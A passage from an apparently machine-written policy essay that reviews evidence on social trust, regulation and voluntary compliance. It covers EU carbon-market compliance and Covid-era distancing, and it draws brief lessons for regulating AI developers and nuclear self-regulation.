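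The unregulated outcome is stable in this model only because harming others brings no profit. An uncivic producer earns no more than a civic one, who even gets a small bonus, which Aghion and colleagues justify by the gains from working with others over time. If polluting saved more money than the bonus is worth, families would have a reason to raise uncivic children as soon as the rules were gone, and the outcome would no longer be stable. But profit from harm creates a prisoner's dilemma and is the usual reason for having enforcement. The model explains why distrustful people vote for rules much better than it explains how trusting societies manage without them.

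Surveys support the claim that distrustful voters want more regulation. In the 1990s, 92 per cent of Russians and 78 per cent of Spaniards wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. Distrustful people also want more state control than others in the same country, though the differences are small. In the former socialist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, which was twice the effect of being unemployed.

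### What happened after socialism

The end of socialism in eastern Europe gave Aghion and colleagues something close to a test of the other half of the model. Governments that had banned nearly all private business suddenly allowed it, in societies where trust was very low. In 1990, Romanians were 32 percentage points more likely than Swedes to distrust others. In the model, such a country moves from a complete ban to a system of corrupt permits. Harmful businesses then enter, corruption rises, people want the old controls back, and fewer families raise their children to be civic.

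Much of this happened. Output fell everywhere at first, and 81 per cent of households in a 2006 survey said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people willing to excuse bribe-taking rose by 7.7 points more than in the established market economies. Hostility to competition also grew faster, and distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more.

The evidence on trust in other people is weaker. General distrust rose by only 2.5 points more than in the market economies, a difference that is not statistically significant. Distrust rose clearly among people aged 16 to 24 relative to the over-65s, which the model predicts because the young are still forming their values. Aghion and colleagues conclude that liberalisation reduced trust, but their data support this only for trust in officials and for young people's trust in others. So much else collapsed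 in those years that it is hard to attribute any of the changes to deregulation alone.

Even so, the episode counts against removing controls in the hope that trust will grow in their place, because people in these countries lost confidence in officials and asked for the controls back.

### Pinotti's rival reading

Pinotti (2009), in *Trust and Regulation*, starts from the same correlation but gives trust a smaller role. In Pinotti's model, preventing harm costs money, and only civic people pay, because their conscience would trouble them otherwise. Trust is just each person's estimate of how many others are civic. People with a low estimate expect more harm and vote for more rules. On this view, trusting countries have light regulation because their businesses do less harm, and people's trust reflects that.

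Direct evidence linking trust to civic behaviour is hard to find across countries, because blood donation and voter turnout depend on how each country organises them. Pinotti therefore compares regions within Italy. In regions where more people trust others, people also tend to donate more blood (a correlation of 0.38) and vote more in referendums (0.48).

If Pinotti is right, simple comparisons of countries misjudge what regulation does. Djankov and colleagues had found that countries with more procedures for opening a business tended to have more water pollution and larger shadow economies (business hidden from the authorities). They took this as a sign that the rules served officials and established firms more than the public. But low trust could lead to both more regulation and more of these problems, just as towns beside rivers may have both higher flood walls and more floods. When Pinotti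 accounted for trust, more procedures were associated with less water pollution, and the link with the shadow economy disappeared.

The evidence that regulation reduces pollution is suggestive but fragile. Trust data are missing for almost a third of the countries, and dropping those countries alone brought the link between regulation and pollution close to zero. Controlling for trust then made the link negative. In a second check, Pinotti used population size to isolate differences in regulation unrelated to trust, since larger countries regulate more but are not more or less trusting. This estimate also linked more regulation to less pollution, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

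Pinotti's evidence on voters is stronger because it compares people who live under the same laws. Among 37,222 people in 32 European countries, those who trusted others had about 15 per cent lower odds of wanting tighter state control of firms than those in the same country who did not. When the comparison also included people in different countries, the gap was about 30 per cent, so roughly half of that larger gap came from differences between countries. Trust mattered most in poorer countries and, once Pinotti allowed for wealth, in those with less corrupt officials.

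Cline and colleagues put more weight on lobbying. They argue that where trust is low, honest trade is expensive, so firms work harder to get rules that keep competitors out, and voters do less to punish the politicians who supply those rules. This fits badly with Pinotti's finding that officials and politicians are no more in favor of regulation than other people and that the self-employed strongly oppose it. But a business owner can dislike regulation in general and still lobby for a rule that shuts out a rival.

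### Trust in people or trust in companies

Confidence in major companies may explain how much state intervention voters want better than the standard trust question does. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…*, ran the same analysis separately for 289 national surveys from 113 countries. In every survey wave, people with more confidence in major companies wanted less state intervention, on average. Confidence in the government made almost no difference. The effect of confidence in companies was modest, about as large as the difference in views between people with secondary and higher education, and it was stronger in individualist countries.

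Czeglédi suggests that people judge companies by their intentions and compare them with an idealised government, so they overlook government failure. This offers a simpler answer to the puzzle about corrupt officials. Voters in low-trust countries may be thinking only about businesses, rather than weighing bad government against worse business as they do in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

Either way, the trust involved is partly trust in institutions. A country where people trust strangers but not technology companies could well demand strict rules for those companies. Generalised trust also doesn't make people want less government in every area. Earlier studies that Czeglédi reviews link it to support for a larger welfare state, and *Trust, Regulation and Redistribution* builds on this contrast by hypothesising that distrustful people want more regulation but less redistribution.

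### Which way causation runs

The sample of 57 countries is small, and they are not fully independent observations, because neighbours such as the Nordic countries share much of their history and law. Old legal traditions may also have influenced both trust and regulation. Countries whose law comes from the French system have, on average, less trust and more rules than those with English or Scandinavian law. Aghion and colleagues considered using legal origin to isolate the effect of regulation on trust, but rejected this because colonisers brought their beliefs along with their laws.

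Later work with more countries finds a weaker link. Cline and colleagues combined eight kinds of business regulation into one index for up to 111 countries. A one-standard-deviation rise in trust, about the gap between Mexico and the United States, went with a fall of 0.27 on the index. With controls for income, population, legal origin and region, the fall was 0.12.

They also found that regulation no longer predicted corruption or a large shadow economy once they accounted for trust, and concluded that lack of trust, not regulation, caused both. But they added income and the other controls in the same step, so those may explain the change instead. To isolate the effect of trust, they used historical rainfall and disease, which predict trust too weakly to show whether it was the cause.

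Following one country over time avoids some of these problems. In *Social Trust and Regulation*, Calcagno and Jackson compared trust in the United States from 1972 to 2017 with the number of binding words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations. Trust fell from just over 45 per cent to just over 30 per cent while the number of rules grew. An unusually large increase in rules predicted a fall in trust of about 1 per cent two years later, but changes in trust did not predict changes in the overall number of rules. If distrust were driving regulation, one would expect the reverse. In mining, however, trust rose after the government added rules.

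Whether trust or regulation changed first is less certain than it looks. The survey did not run every year, so Calcagno and Jackson estimated 19 of the annual trust figures from the surveys before and after each gap. A figure for one year can therefore contain information from a later one, which weakens a test of which came first. *Social trust and markets* (Calcagno and Jackson, 2026), which used a slightly longer series, found that regulation predicted falling trust among people under 42. In the full sample, faster growth in trust went with slightly faster growth in regulation, contrary to the usual pattern.

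Rules could damage trust even without corruption. In *Externalities and Distrust*, Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule defines decent behaviour, so people notice who breaks it and trust others less. A large survey experiment after the Covid-19 pandemic supported this. If they are right, the damage comes from visible breaches, and a rule that nobody enforces could be worse for trust than one that people obey.

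Enforcement does not seem to reduce trust in regulators. *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2025) reports no overall effect on trust, and a small positive effect when enforcement is especially strict and punitive. In *Regulation, Trust and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2026), Calveras, Ganuza and Gómez argue that trust, enforcement and responsible conduct by companies can reinforce one another under plausible conditions. Their argument is closer to the laboratory results than to the idea that trust can replace enforcement.

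### From what voters want to what is safe

Calcagno and Jackson recommend cutting regulation, above all in finance, partly because they expect trust to rise as a result. But their data do not measure the harm that the rules prevent, so they cannot show that the cuts would be safe. Similarly, the comparisons between countries show that distrustful voters ask for more rules, but not whether a government that satisfies its voters regulates enough.

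The count of procedures also doesn't measure enforcement. It covers what people must do before they open a business, not what happens to them if they later pollute a river. A country can register a company in a day and still have strict inspectors and heavy fines, and many high-trust countries also have effective courts. Light entry rules may even depend on such penalties. Pinotti notes that governments everywhere regulate heavily where the risk of harm is large, as in health care and public utilities. In climate policy, high-trust countries tend to have stricter rules.

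Aghion and colleagues' model gives little support to light rules for dangerous technology. In the example above, where an uncivic business did harm worth 2, society was better off without rules once about 73 per cent of people were civic. If the harm is 10, the required share is about 95 per cent, and if it is 100, about 99.5 per cent. No country's trust score comes near that level, although a trust score is not a count of civic people. As the possible harm grows, a society can rely less on most people being decent, because a few exceptions can outweigh the benefits.

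Trust may also do less to prevent harm than simple correlations suggest. *Cooperation without Culture?* (Robbins 2013) examined homicide rates in 118 countries between 1995 and 2009. After controlling for national income and property rights, 10 points more trust went with about 17 per cent fewer homicides. Adding income inequality reduced the figure to about 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and with further controls it was practically zero. Inequality may cause both distrust and violence, or distrust may lead to violence through inequality, and the data cannot separate the two. Homicide is very different from corporate misconduct, but the result is a reason not to treat a country's trust score as a forecast of how its people will behave.

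In Pinotti's model, voters choose rules based on how civic-minded they believe others are, but the harm depends on how civic-minded others actually are. If people trust an industry as they trust their neighbours, and the industry does not deserve it, they will vote for rules that are too weak. High trust may therefore help explain why a country passes a law without penalties, as Japan did for AI, but it is not evidence that companies will obey that law.

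## Compliance with the same carbon market rules across Europe

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases, applies nearly the same law in countries with different levels of trust, so it can help show whether companies in trusting countries obey the law more. It began in 2005 and has covered power stations, factories and airlines in up to 31 countries, including Denmark, where people trust strangers a great deal, and Portugal, where they trust them less.

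Companies report the emissions of each installation (a single site such as a power station or a steelworks) every year, after an accredited outside auditor has checked the figures. They must then surrender one allowance for each tonne emitted. Companies received most of their allowances free in the early years and can buy more from each other. A company that surrenders too few must pay a fine, which the EU set at 40 euros per missing tonne for 2005–07 and 100 euros from 2008. It must also surrender the missing allowances the following year.

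If the fine were certain, trust would hardly matter, because even a company with no conscience and no faith in its competitors would comply. In the years researchers have studied, allowances cost much less than the fine. A company that saved 20 euros by not buying one would be fined 100 euros and still have to buy it. But enforcement was patchy. In *Trust and compliance*, Jo (2018) reviewed governments' reports for 2005 and found that only Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom had fined anyone, although most countries had violators. The Italian authority had no power to impose sanctions itself. The German authority issued its fines for 2005 two years late, and 11 of its 16 cases went to appeal.

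### Trust and the rate of breaches

Jo used this patchiness to look for an effect of trust. The first version of the study, *Trust, Compliance and International Regulation* (Jo, 2018), draws on records of more than 16,000 installations in 31 countries from 2005 to 2015, though the analysis leaves out Croatia and five countries with very few installations. Jo measures trust by each country's average answer to the standard trust question in the European Social Survey, on a scale from 0 to 10. The averages range from 3.8 in Portugal to 6.9 in Denmark.

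On average, 3.2 per cent of yearly records show a breach. The rate was below 1 per cent in half the countries and close to or above 10 per cent in Bulgaria, Italy and Slovakia. It was 1.6 percentage points lower where trust was one standard deviation (0.95 points on the scale) higher. A link remained after Jo controlled for national income, education, the rule of law and the size and finances of the companies.

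However, trusting countries may simply have better regulators, and no rule-of-law index fully measures the quality of regulators. Jo tried two ways to get around this problem.

In one test, Jo predicted each country's trust from the trust of people whose parents had emigrated from it. Someone born in Spain to British parents has probably picked up some of their trust in others, but British regulators have not shaped that person's views, and that person has no say in whether a British power station surrenders its allowances. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrument. Using only the part of each country's trust predicted this way, Jo estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise, roughly the difference between Italy and the Netherlands, was associated with 2.4 points fewer breaches. The estimate from a simpler linear model was 1.75 times its standard error, below the usual threshold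 for statistical significance.

The instrument does not remove all influence of national institutions, because the parents learned to trust or distrust under the courts and officials of the country they left. If those officials were unreliable then and still are, the children's distrust will correlate with weak enforcement in that country, even though neither causes the other.

The second approach is more convincing because it compares companies under the same regulator. Foreign multinationals owned 4,310 of the installations, so Jo could test, for example, whether plants in Germany with a Norwegian parent company complied more than those with a Greek one. The parents came from 44 countries, some outside Europe, and for these Jo took trust from the World Values Survey. Having a parent in Norway, the most trusting home country, rather than the Philippines, the least trusting, was associated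 with a probability of a breach that was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference equal to 47 per cent of the average rate.

The May 2019 revision of *Trust and compliance* gives a lower estimate of 1.2 points, or 37 per cent. This estimate is probably better because it compares plants in the same country and year, which rules out more alternative explanations. The published article, *Culture and Compliance* (Jo, 2021), still compares home countries but treats trust as one of several indicators of culture. Measures of morality and civic virtue gave similar results, so the effect may not be specific to trust.

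Jo describes the effect of trust as comparable to that of inspections and fines, which cut violations by 42 and 52 per cent in two American studies of paper and steel mills. This comparison overstates the relative effect of trust. The American mills broke the rules far more often, so those percentages amount to reductions of 10 and 32 percentage points, compared with 1.2 or 1.5 in Europe. They also measure what ordinary enforcement achieved, while Jo's figure covers the whole range of trust from the Philippines to Norway, and most pairs of home countries differ much less in trust.

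### Conscience or expectations

Jo suggests two reasons why companies in more trusting societies might comply more. People there may have a stronger sense of duty and bring it to the companies they run. Or companies may expect others to comply and not want to be the exception.

Jo explains the second reason with a small model. Each company has a level of emissions between 0 and 1 that suits it best. It loses both by moving away from that level and by emitting more or less than it expects others to emit. In a trusting country, it expects them to emit less.

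Suppose both motives count equally, losses grow with the square of the distance, and the legal limit is 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the harm a company's emissions do to itself.) A company whose best level is 0.9 and which expects 0.4 from others would like to emit 0.65, halfway between the two. Cutting to the limit adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to its losses, so it breaks the rule if the expected fine is 0.01 and obeys if the fine is 0.04. If it expects 0.6 from others, it would like to emit 0.75. Obeying then adds 0.0625 to its losses, so it breaks the rule with either fine.

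| Expected fine | Companies breaking the rule if they expect 0.4 from others (%) | If they expect 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that companies' best levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example of two AI developers, trust can replace part of the fine until the fine is large enough to work without trust. With no fine (the first row), trust still helps here, but many companies break the rule anyway. The European data can't test that case because every installation was liable to a fine.

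The data offer some evidence on which reason matters more. If companies were mainly adjusting to their neighbours, trust in the region around the plant should affect compliance, but it had no detectable effect once Jo took the parent company's home country into account. How much people in the parent's country trusted people in the host country did not matter either. French companies were no more likely to comply in Belgium, which the French tend to trust, than in Britain, which they tend not to.

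This looks more like trustworthiness than trust, because companies seem to bring their habits from home, whatever they think of people in the host country. But Jo points out that a company may fear for its reputation at home. When American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015, its shares fell almost 20 per cent in Frankfurt on the next trading day, though the risk of such a loss had evidently not deterred the company. Companies from trusting countries may also know the rules better. Jo controls for characteristics of the company and the host country, but not for the home country's wealth or its companies' experience with environmental law.

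### Breaches on paper and hidden breaches

In Jo's data, 59 per cent of the breaches date from 2005, when many had little to do with honesty. Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2023), in *Policing carbon markets*, interviewed 11 national regulators, several of whom recalled companies that did not know whether the system covered them. The Belgian registry required an electronic identity card that American users could not get. A software error in France deleted imported allowances and turned compliant companies into violators. When Jo excluded 2005, the ranking of countries was similar, but the differences between them were smaller.

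Later records have problems too. French law gives a late company a warning and another month to comply, so the real deadline is a month later than elsewhere. Another regulator let companies count surplus allowances from one year towards the next, which could make the central database list them as non-compliant in the second year. From 2006 on, the official rate of breaches averaged 1.2 per cent, but Calel and colleagues get 4 per cent when they apply the legal definition strictly. Breaches are so rare that such differences could explain much of the gap between countries. They affect the comparison of multinationals less, because plants in the same country all deal with the same authorities.

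Jo's measure also misses companies that lie about their emissions, because it only records whether they surrendered enough allowances for what they reported. Calel and colleagues looked for false reports by checking the figures against Benford's law. In many sets of genuine figures, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1, and fewer begin with each higher digit. After the fine rose in 2008, reports from small plants, which have looser monitoring rules, departed from this pattern slightly more than before, while those from large plants came closer to it. This suggests that some small plants responded to the higher fine by hiding their breaches, though the method can't identify which ones. It is unknown whether companies from trusting countries also lie less.

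Carbon emissions are easier to monitor than many other risks, because an auditor can check a plant's reported emissions against the fuel it has bought. AI regulators have no comparable figure for how careful a developer has been.

Weak checks can also do damage in a country whose own companies are reliable, because outsiders can exploit them. Danish installations came close to full compliance, according to *Businesses from trusting countries are more likely to comply with environmental regulations* (2018), Jo's summary for the climate research centre CCCEP. But the Danish registry had some of the weakest identity checks in the system, and anyone could open a trading account there. In 2008 and 2009 criminals used carbon trading to steal between 5 and 10 billion euros in value-added tax across Europe. Calel and colleagues report that Denmark accounted for about 45 per cent of new accounts and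 40 per cent of allowance transactions in this period. The registry closed more than 1,000 accounts once it asked their holders for identification. Nobody has shown that Danish trust caused the weak checks.

### The fines that regulators did not collect

In the published version of their study, Calel and colleagues (2025) estimate that violators should have paid 13 billion euros in fines, of which regulators appear to have collected 2.1 billion. Differences in the size and likelihood of fines explain only about a tenth of the variation in compliance. Publishing the names of violators had little discernible effect. Economists call this combination of high compliance and little enforcement Harrington's paradox, after Winston Harrington, who analysed it in 1988.

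There are more ordinary explanations than trust for why companies complied. Compliance was cheap because companies together had more allowances than they needed. Up to 2020, they emitted 94.6 per cent of what their allowances and imported credits permitted. Violators also gained little, since they still owed the missing allowances. Regulators telephoned companies before the deadline, accepted late allowances and blocked the accounts of some bankrupt companies. A company might well comply under such pressure without ever being fined.

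Calel and colleagues found far fewer breaches where enforcement was more likely (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation overstates the link, because they counted enforcement as certain wherever nobody had broken the rules. Neither they nor Jo tested whether trust matters more or less where fines are likely, which could show whether trust and enforcement are substitutes or complements in this market. Jo's results are evidence that a company's home culture adds something to a system of audits and fines, but they don't show what the same companies would do if the law had no penalty.

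Trusting countries still enforce the rules. According to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), regulators in Norway, Finland and the Netherlands examined every installation's emissions report in detail in 2024, as did those in Poland and Portugal. Germany examined 27 per cent and Sweden 5 per cent. Violators can go to prison in eight countries, including Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Nine countries fined a total of 31 of the system's 8,704 installations for surrendering too few allowances.

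Calel and colleagues doubt that a relaxed approach will be enough once allowances become scarce and compliance expensive. That point may come later than they expected, because the Commission proposed in July 2026 to cut emissions under the system more slowly from 2031 (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*, Carbon Brief).

### Why trusting countries have stricter climate policy

Countries with more social trust regulate business entry and labour markets less, but Jo found that they have stricter climate policies. Norway and Sweden, for example, set targets of 67.5 and 50 per cent renewable energy by 2020, when the EU as a whole was aiming for 20 per cent. On two broader indices of climate and environmental policy, rules are also stricter where trust is higher.

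In the 2018 version, Jo attributes the contrast to who wants the rules. Governments regulate business in response to voters at home, and distrustful voters ask for more regulation. Climate policy responds to a goal that many countries share, and public demand for environmental rules hardly varies with trust. But trust lowers the cost of enforcement, so a government that expects companies to comply is readier to set a strict rule because it can do so without paying for many inspectors and court cases. Consistent with this, once Jo controlled for wealth, trust had no link to a climate measure that countries had not chosen for themselves.

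The explanation is plausible, but Jo tested only its first step, that trust leads to compliance, and not whether governments set stricter rules because they expected compliance. Cheap enforcement should also encourage strict business rules, so Jo has to assume that voters' wishes outweigh this effect for those rules. The renewable targets are also a doubtful measure, because Norway and Sweden already had much hydropower. Jo left this argument out of the 2019 revision. If it is right, though, governments in trusting countries pass stricter climate rules, rather than doing without them, because they can rely on their citizens to comply.

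## Voluntary compliance during the Covid-19 pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic comes closer than the European carbon market to showing what people do when a rule has no penalty. In 2020 many governments ordered people to stay at home, while Sweden mostly asked them to keep their distance. Governments that gave orders also relied on goodwill, because the police could not check who was meeting in private homes.

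### Sweden and its neighbours

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have similar cultures, economies and health systems, and trust is high in all four, but their early responses to the virus differed. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Denmark, Finland and Norway introduced binding restrictions in March 2020 and closed schools, kindergartens and many workplaces. Sweden relied mainly on recommendations and kept schools open for younger children, although it did limit public gatherings, ban visits to care homes and move older pupils to distance learning.

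Forthun and colleagues compared deaths in each country with the number predicted from its 2010 to 2019 trend, adjusting for age and sex. The difference, known as excess mortality, does not depend on how each country records Covid deaths.

| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 |
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 |
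| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 |

Sweden did far worse than its neighbours in 2020, with roughly 7,500 excess deaths in a country of about ten million. Over all three years, however, its excess mortality was level with Norway's and below Finland's. These totals are too uncertain for a firm ranking (the 95 per cent interval for Sweden runs from −6 to 240), but *The aftermath of COVID-19*, which uses 2015–19 as its baseline, also finds similar totals in Sweden, Norway and Denmark and about twice as much excess mortality in Finland.

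Timing probably explains part of the reversal. By November 2021, roughly twice as many people had caught the virus in Sweden as in the neighbouring countries. Many of the frailest Swedes had already died, and many others had some immunity. The neighbours lifted their last restrictions in early 2022, and the virus then spread widely there. Their restrictions may have postponed some deaths rather than prevented them. Two more years of life are still worth a great deal, but the three-year total does not reflect them. Forthun and colleagues do not try to establish how much of the difference was due to policy. They also note that unusually few Swedes died in 2019, which may have left more frail people at risk in 2020.

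Sweden's COVID-19 commission (2022) called the choice of voluntary measures "fundamentally correct". It valued the freedom people had kept and doubted that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary, since many countries that imposed them had done worse. But it concluded that the measures were too few and came too late. It said Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres, hairdressers and other indoor meeting places in mid-March 2020. The country did not lower its limit on public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March, and a law allowing wider compulsory measures came into force only in January 2021. The commission had already criticised the "slowness of response" in an interim report, *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021).

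These criticisms concern the authorities more than the public. Sweden's deaths in spring 2020 are weak evidence that people ignore recommendations, because the government asked for less than neighbouring countries required and acted later. Comparing Sweden with its neighbours therefore cannot separate the effect of voluntary compliance from that of acting slowly.

Some people could not follow the advice however much they trusted the government. Working from home is easy for someone with a desk job and a spare room, but not for a care worker who lives with elderly parents. The commission found that the measures often suited the well-educated middle class best.

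It also thought that the Public Health Agency should have phrased its recommendations as clear rules of conduct. Some evidence from Swedish employers suggests that a formal rule can influence behaviour even without a penalty. When Sweden abolished an unenforced law on advertising job vacancies, employers advertised fewer of them. The legal scholar Yuval Feldman describes this study, by Axel Cronert, in *Cross-Cultural Level*, a chapter of the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?* (2025). If the result holds more widely, even people who comply without fear of punishment may need a formal law to follow.

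### Trust and movement

Comparing regions within a country avoids some of these problems, because people there live under much the same orders. Several teams used mobile phone location data to measure how much people reduced their movement. Such data are more reliable than asking people whether they obeyed. But the teams meant different things by trust, which affects what their results show.

*Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19*, by Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov (2020), compares movement in European regions before and after governments announced lockdowns. People in regions where trust in politicians had been high before the pandemic cut their non-essential trips more than people in low-trust regions did, and the difference was larger where the rules were stricter. Trust and strict orders were therefore complements, much as trust and penalties were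 in the laboratory.

Political support had a similar effect in Italy. Barbieri and Bonini (2021), in *Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found more distancing in provinces that supported the government, while those with many protest votes "virtually disregarded" the lockdown. These orders were binding, so making them compulsory did not make up for distrust of the government that issued them. Which part of the state people trust may also matter. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* links compliance to trust in health authorities rather than in politicians.

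Civic norms led people to keep their distance before they were ordered to and after the orders ended, which is the best evidence from the pandemic that norms can partly replace enforcement. *Asocial capital*, by Ruben Durante, Luigi Guiso and Giorgio Gulino (2021), compared Italian provinces by their civic capital, meaning the values that lead people to consider the interests of others. Between January and May 2020, movement fell more in provinces with more civic capital, both before and after the national lockdown began. *Civic capital and social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic*, by John Barrios and colleagues (2021), found the same pattern in American counties and European regions. When American states reopened, people in counties with more civic capital kept their distance for longer.

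The evidence linking trust in other people to compliance is weaker. Christos Makridis and Cary Wu, in *How social capital helps communities weather the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), cite a Chinese survey in which avoiding exposure to the virus was most strongly linked to trust in government and only weakly linked to trust in other people. They also cite a study of two forms of social capital in American counties. Counties with more commitment to social institutions distanced more, but those with a stronger history of taking part in community activities distanced less, perhaps because people in close communities had more gatherings to give up.

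Many studies cannot make such distinctions because they combine different measures in one index. Social capital was the second most important correlate of distancing in *Pandemic responsiveness*, another study of American counties, but the index covers voter turnout, nonprofit organisations, single-person households, census response and violent crime. *Social capital and the COVID-19 pandemic threat* reports that higher social capital accounted for 12 to 32 per cent fewer cases in separate analyses of seven European countries in spring 2020. Neither result shows whether trusting strangers helps.

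A survey of 26,000 people in eight Western countries during the first wave suggests that trust may not improve compliance. Feldman reports in *Voluntary Compliance and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, another chapter of the book, that neither trust in other people nor trust in institutions did so. People protected themselves more if they feared the disease or felt able to do something about it. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, so the phone data probably deserve more weight. But it also points to a personal benefit of compliance, since someone who stays at home is less likely to fall ill. Part of what looks like restraint for the sake of others is therefore self-protection, which requires no trust.

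### Comparisons between countries

The best-known comparison of countries, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022, *The Lancet*), examined infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other, and where governments were less corrupt. The link was stronger for trust in other people than for trust in government. Countries' scores for pandemic preparedness hardly predicted infections.

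The *Lancet* study had to estimate infections because most were never counted. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths adjusted for age and found that better-prepared countries had fewer. That challenges the *Lancet* study's finding on preparedness more than its finding on trust, but it shows how much such comparisons depend on the measure. The *Lancet* study was also exploratory, and high trust tends to go with honest and capable government, which may be what lowered infection rates. The weak results for trust in other people within countries give some support to this doubt.

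In the data Feldman reports, Denmark and Norway had the highest trust and almost no excess deaths, while Poland had low trust and the most excess deaths. There are exceptions to this pattern. The United States had more deaths than its level of trust would suggest, and New Zealand had fewer deaths than in normal times although trust there was only moderate. New Zealand had closed its borders and imposed a strict lockdown early, so firm measures can evidently succeed without exceptional trust.

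### When governments can rely on goodwill

Feldman examines when the state can trust people to obey without coercion, whereas most research on trust in government is about whether people trust the state. In the book's *Author's Note*, Feldman argues that people who comply willingly do so for longer and more conscientiously than people who fear a fine, yet regulators seldom rely on willing compliance. Feldman defends trust as a long-term strategy but concedes that regulators have reason to hesitate, because they can rarely tell in advance how many people will cooperate (*Introduction*).

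Studies of cooperation give only a rough idea of how common conditional cooperators are. According to *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, the book's chapter on risks, about half the participants in one public goods experiment were conditional cooperators and about a third were free riders. Other estimates of the share of conditional cooperators range from 25 to 62 per cent.

People's honesty also depends on how much money they give up by being honest. In an experiment that Feldman describes, participants played a chief executive who could earn more by illegally overstating the company's profits. About a third told the truth, but fewer did so as the extra pay for lying rose. In the lost-wallet study, by contrast, people were more honest when the wallet held more money. The executive's choice is closer to that of a company in a race, since the victims are anonymous investors rather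 than one person who has lost a wallet.

Conditional cooperators can make compliance unstable. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 10 never follow a rule, 40 always do, and 50 follow it as long as at least 85 of the 100 comply. Ninety people comply, and the arrangement holds. If six of the reliable people give up, only 84 comply, so the 50 conditional cooperators stop as well and 34 are left. Six extra defections have cost 56 people's compliance. A false rumour that only 80 people comply could also set off a collapse, although nobody had yet changed their behaviour. (These numbers are invented, and in a real population people's thresholds would vary, so compliance might fall more slowly or stop falling partway.)

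In such a group, enforcement may only need to keep a few waverers in line and show the others that most people comply. Feldman therefore expects governments to keep monitoring people even when they trust them, which reduces the savings that make trust attractive. Monitoring and sanctions may also reduce goodwill, as the fine did in the Israeli day-care centres.

A minority that ignores the rules does harm even if nobody copies it. Its members benefit from other people's restraint without accepting the same limits themselves. If neighbours or customers punish offenders in place of the courts, they may do so without proper evidence or more harshly than the offence deserves.

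How regulators can encourage compliance also depends on what they can observe. Vaccination was easy to reward because it is a single act that a clinic records. Israel's Green Pass, for example, spared vaccinated people from quarantine and gave them easier access to restaurants, and vaccination rose around the time of its announcement. Masks work only if people wear them properly for hours, often where nobody is checking, so governments could do little beyond persuasion to get people to wear them at private parties.

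Feldman advises regulators to consider how well people must comply, how many must comply and how much harm misplaced trust could cause. In *Can Governments Trust Their Citizens?* (2025), a summary of the book's argument, Feldman also proposes "differentiated trust", in which regulators would use data to distinguish people who cooperate from those who abuse trust, and focus enforcement on those who abuse it.

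This may be easier with companies than with citizens. *Can Corporations Be Trusted?*, a follow-up article, points out that companies deal with regulators repeatedly, care about their reputation and keep records that an inspector can examine. They also cannot claim that a regulator violates their personal autonomy by holding their past conduct against them. But competition and duties to shareholders, which households did not face when deciding whether to stay at home in the pandemic, may weaken companies' motives to comply voluntarily.

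### Average compliance and the single defector

An epidemic can shrink even if some people ignore the rules. Suppose that an infected person who ignores the advice infects two others on average, and one who follows it infects 0.8. If 90 per cent of people follow it, the overall average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.92. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last. The outbreak shrinks as long as more than about 83 per cent comply, and below that level each additional person who complies still slows it. (This assumes that people who ignore the advice are no more likely than others to catch the virus.)

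A ban on a dangerous technology may allow no such margin. If ten laboratories agree not to build a system that could cause a catastrophe and nine keep their word, compliance is 90 per cent, as in the epidemic, but the tenth can still cause the catastrophe. The chance that everyone complies also falls as the number of parties grows, as in the earlier example of a developer with five rivals.

The pandemic studies show that trust in government and civic norms can raise average compliance. But a ban of this kind depends on whether the least trustworthy party complies, and average compliance is very weak evidence of that. By Feldman's criteria, the ban is a poor candidate for voluntary compliance because everyone must comply and misplaced trust could be disastrous.

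Some risks from technology are more like an epidemic, in that harm grows with the number of careless companies, so raising average compliance reduces it. Enforcing a ban on a few companies may also be easier than enforcing a lockdown. Governments had to trust millions of households because they could not watch them all, but only a small number of companies can build the most capable AI models. A regulator could watch each of them closely if it had access to their computers and knew what a breach looked like.

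## Self-regulation in American nuclear power and chemicals

Two American industries began to regulate themselves, each after a disaster. The owners of nuclear power plants founded a safety body in 1979, and chemical companies adopted a common programme in 1989. The nuclear body gained a reputation for making plants much safer, while members of the chemical programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Both industries operated in the same society, so Americans' general trust in strangers cannot explain the difference.

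### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The public and regulators turned against the whole industry, and the owners of other plants saw that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) describes how they responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and credits this self-regulation with transforming the safety of American plants.

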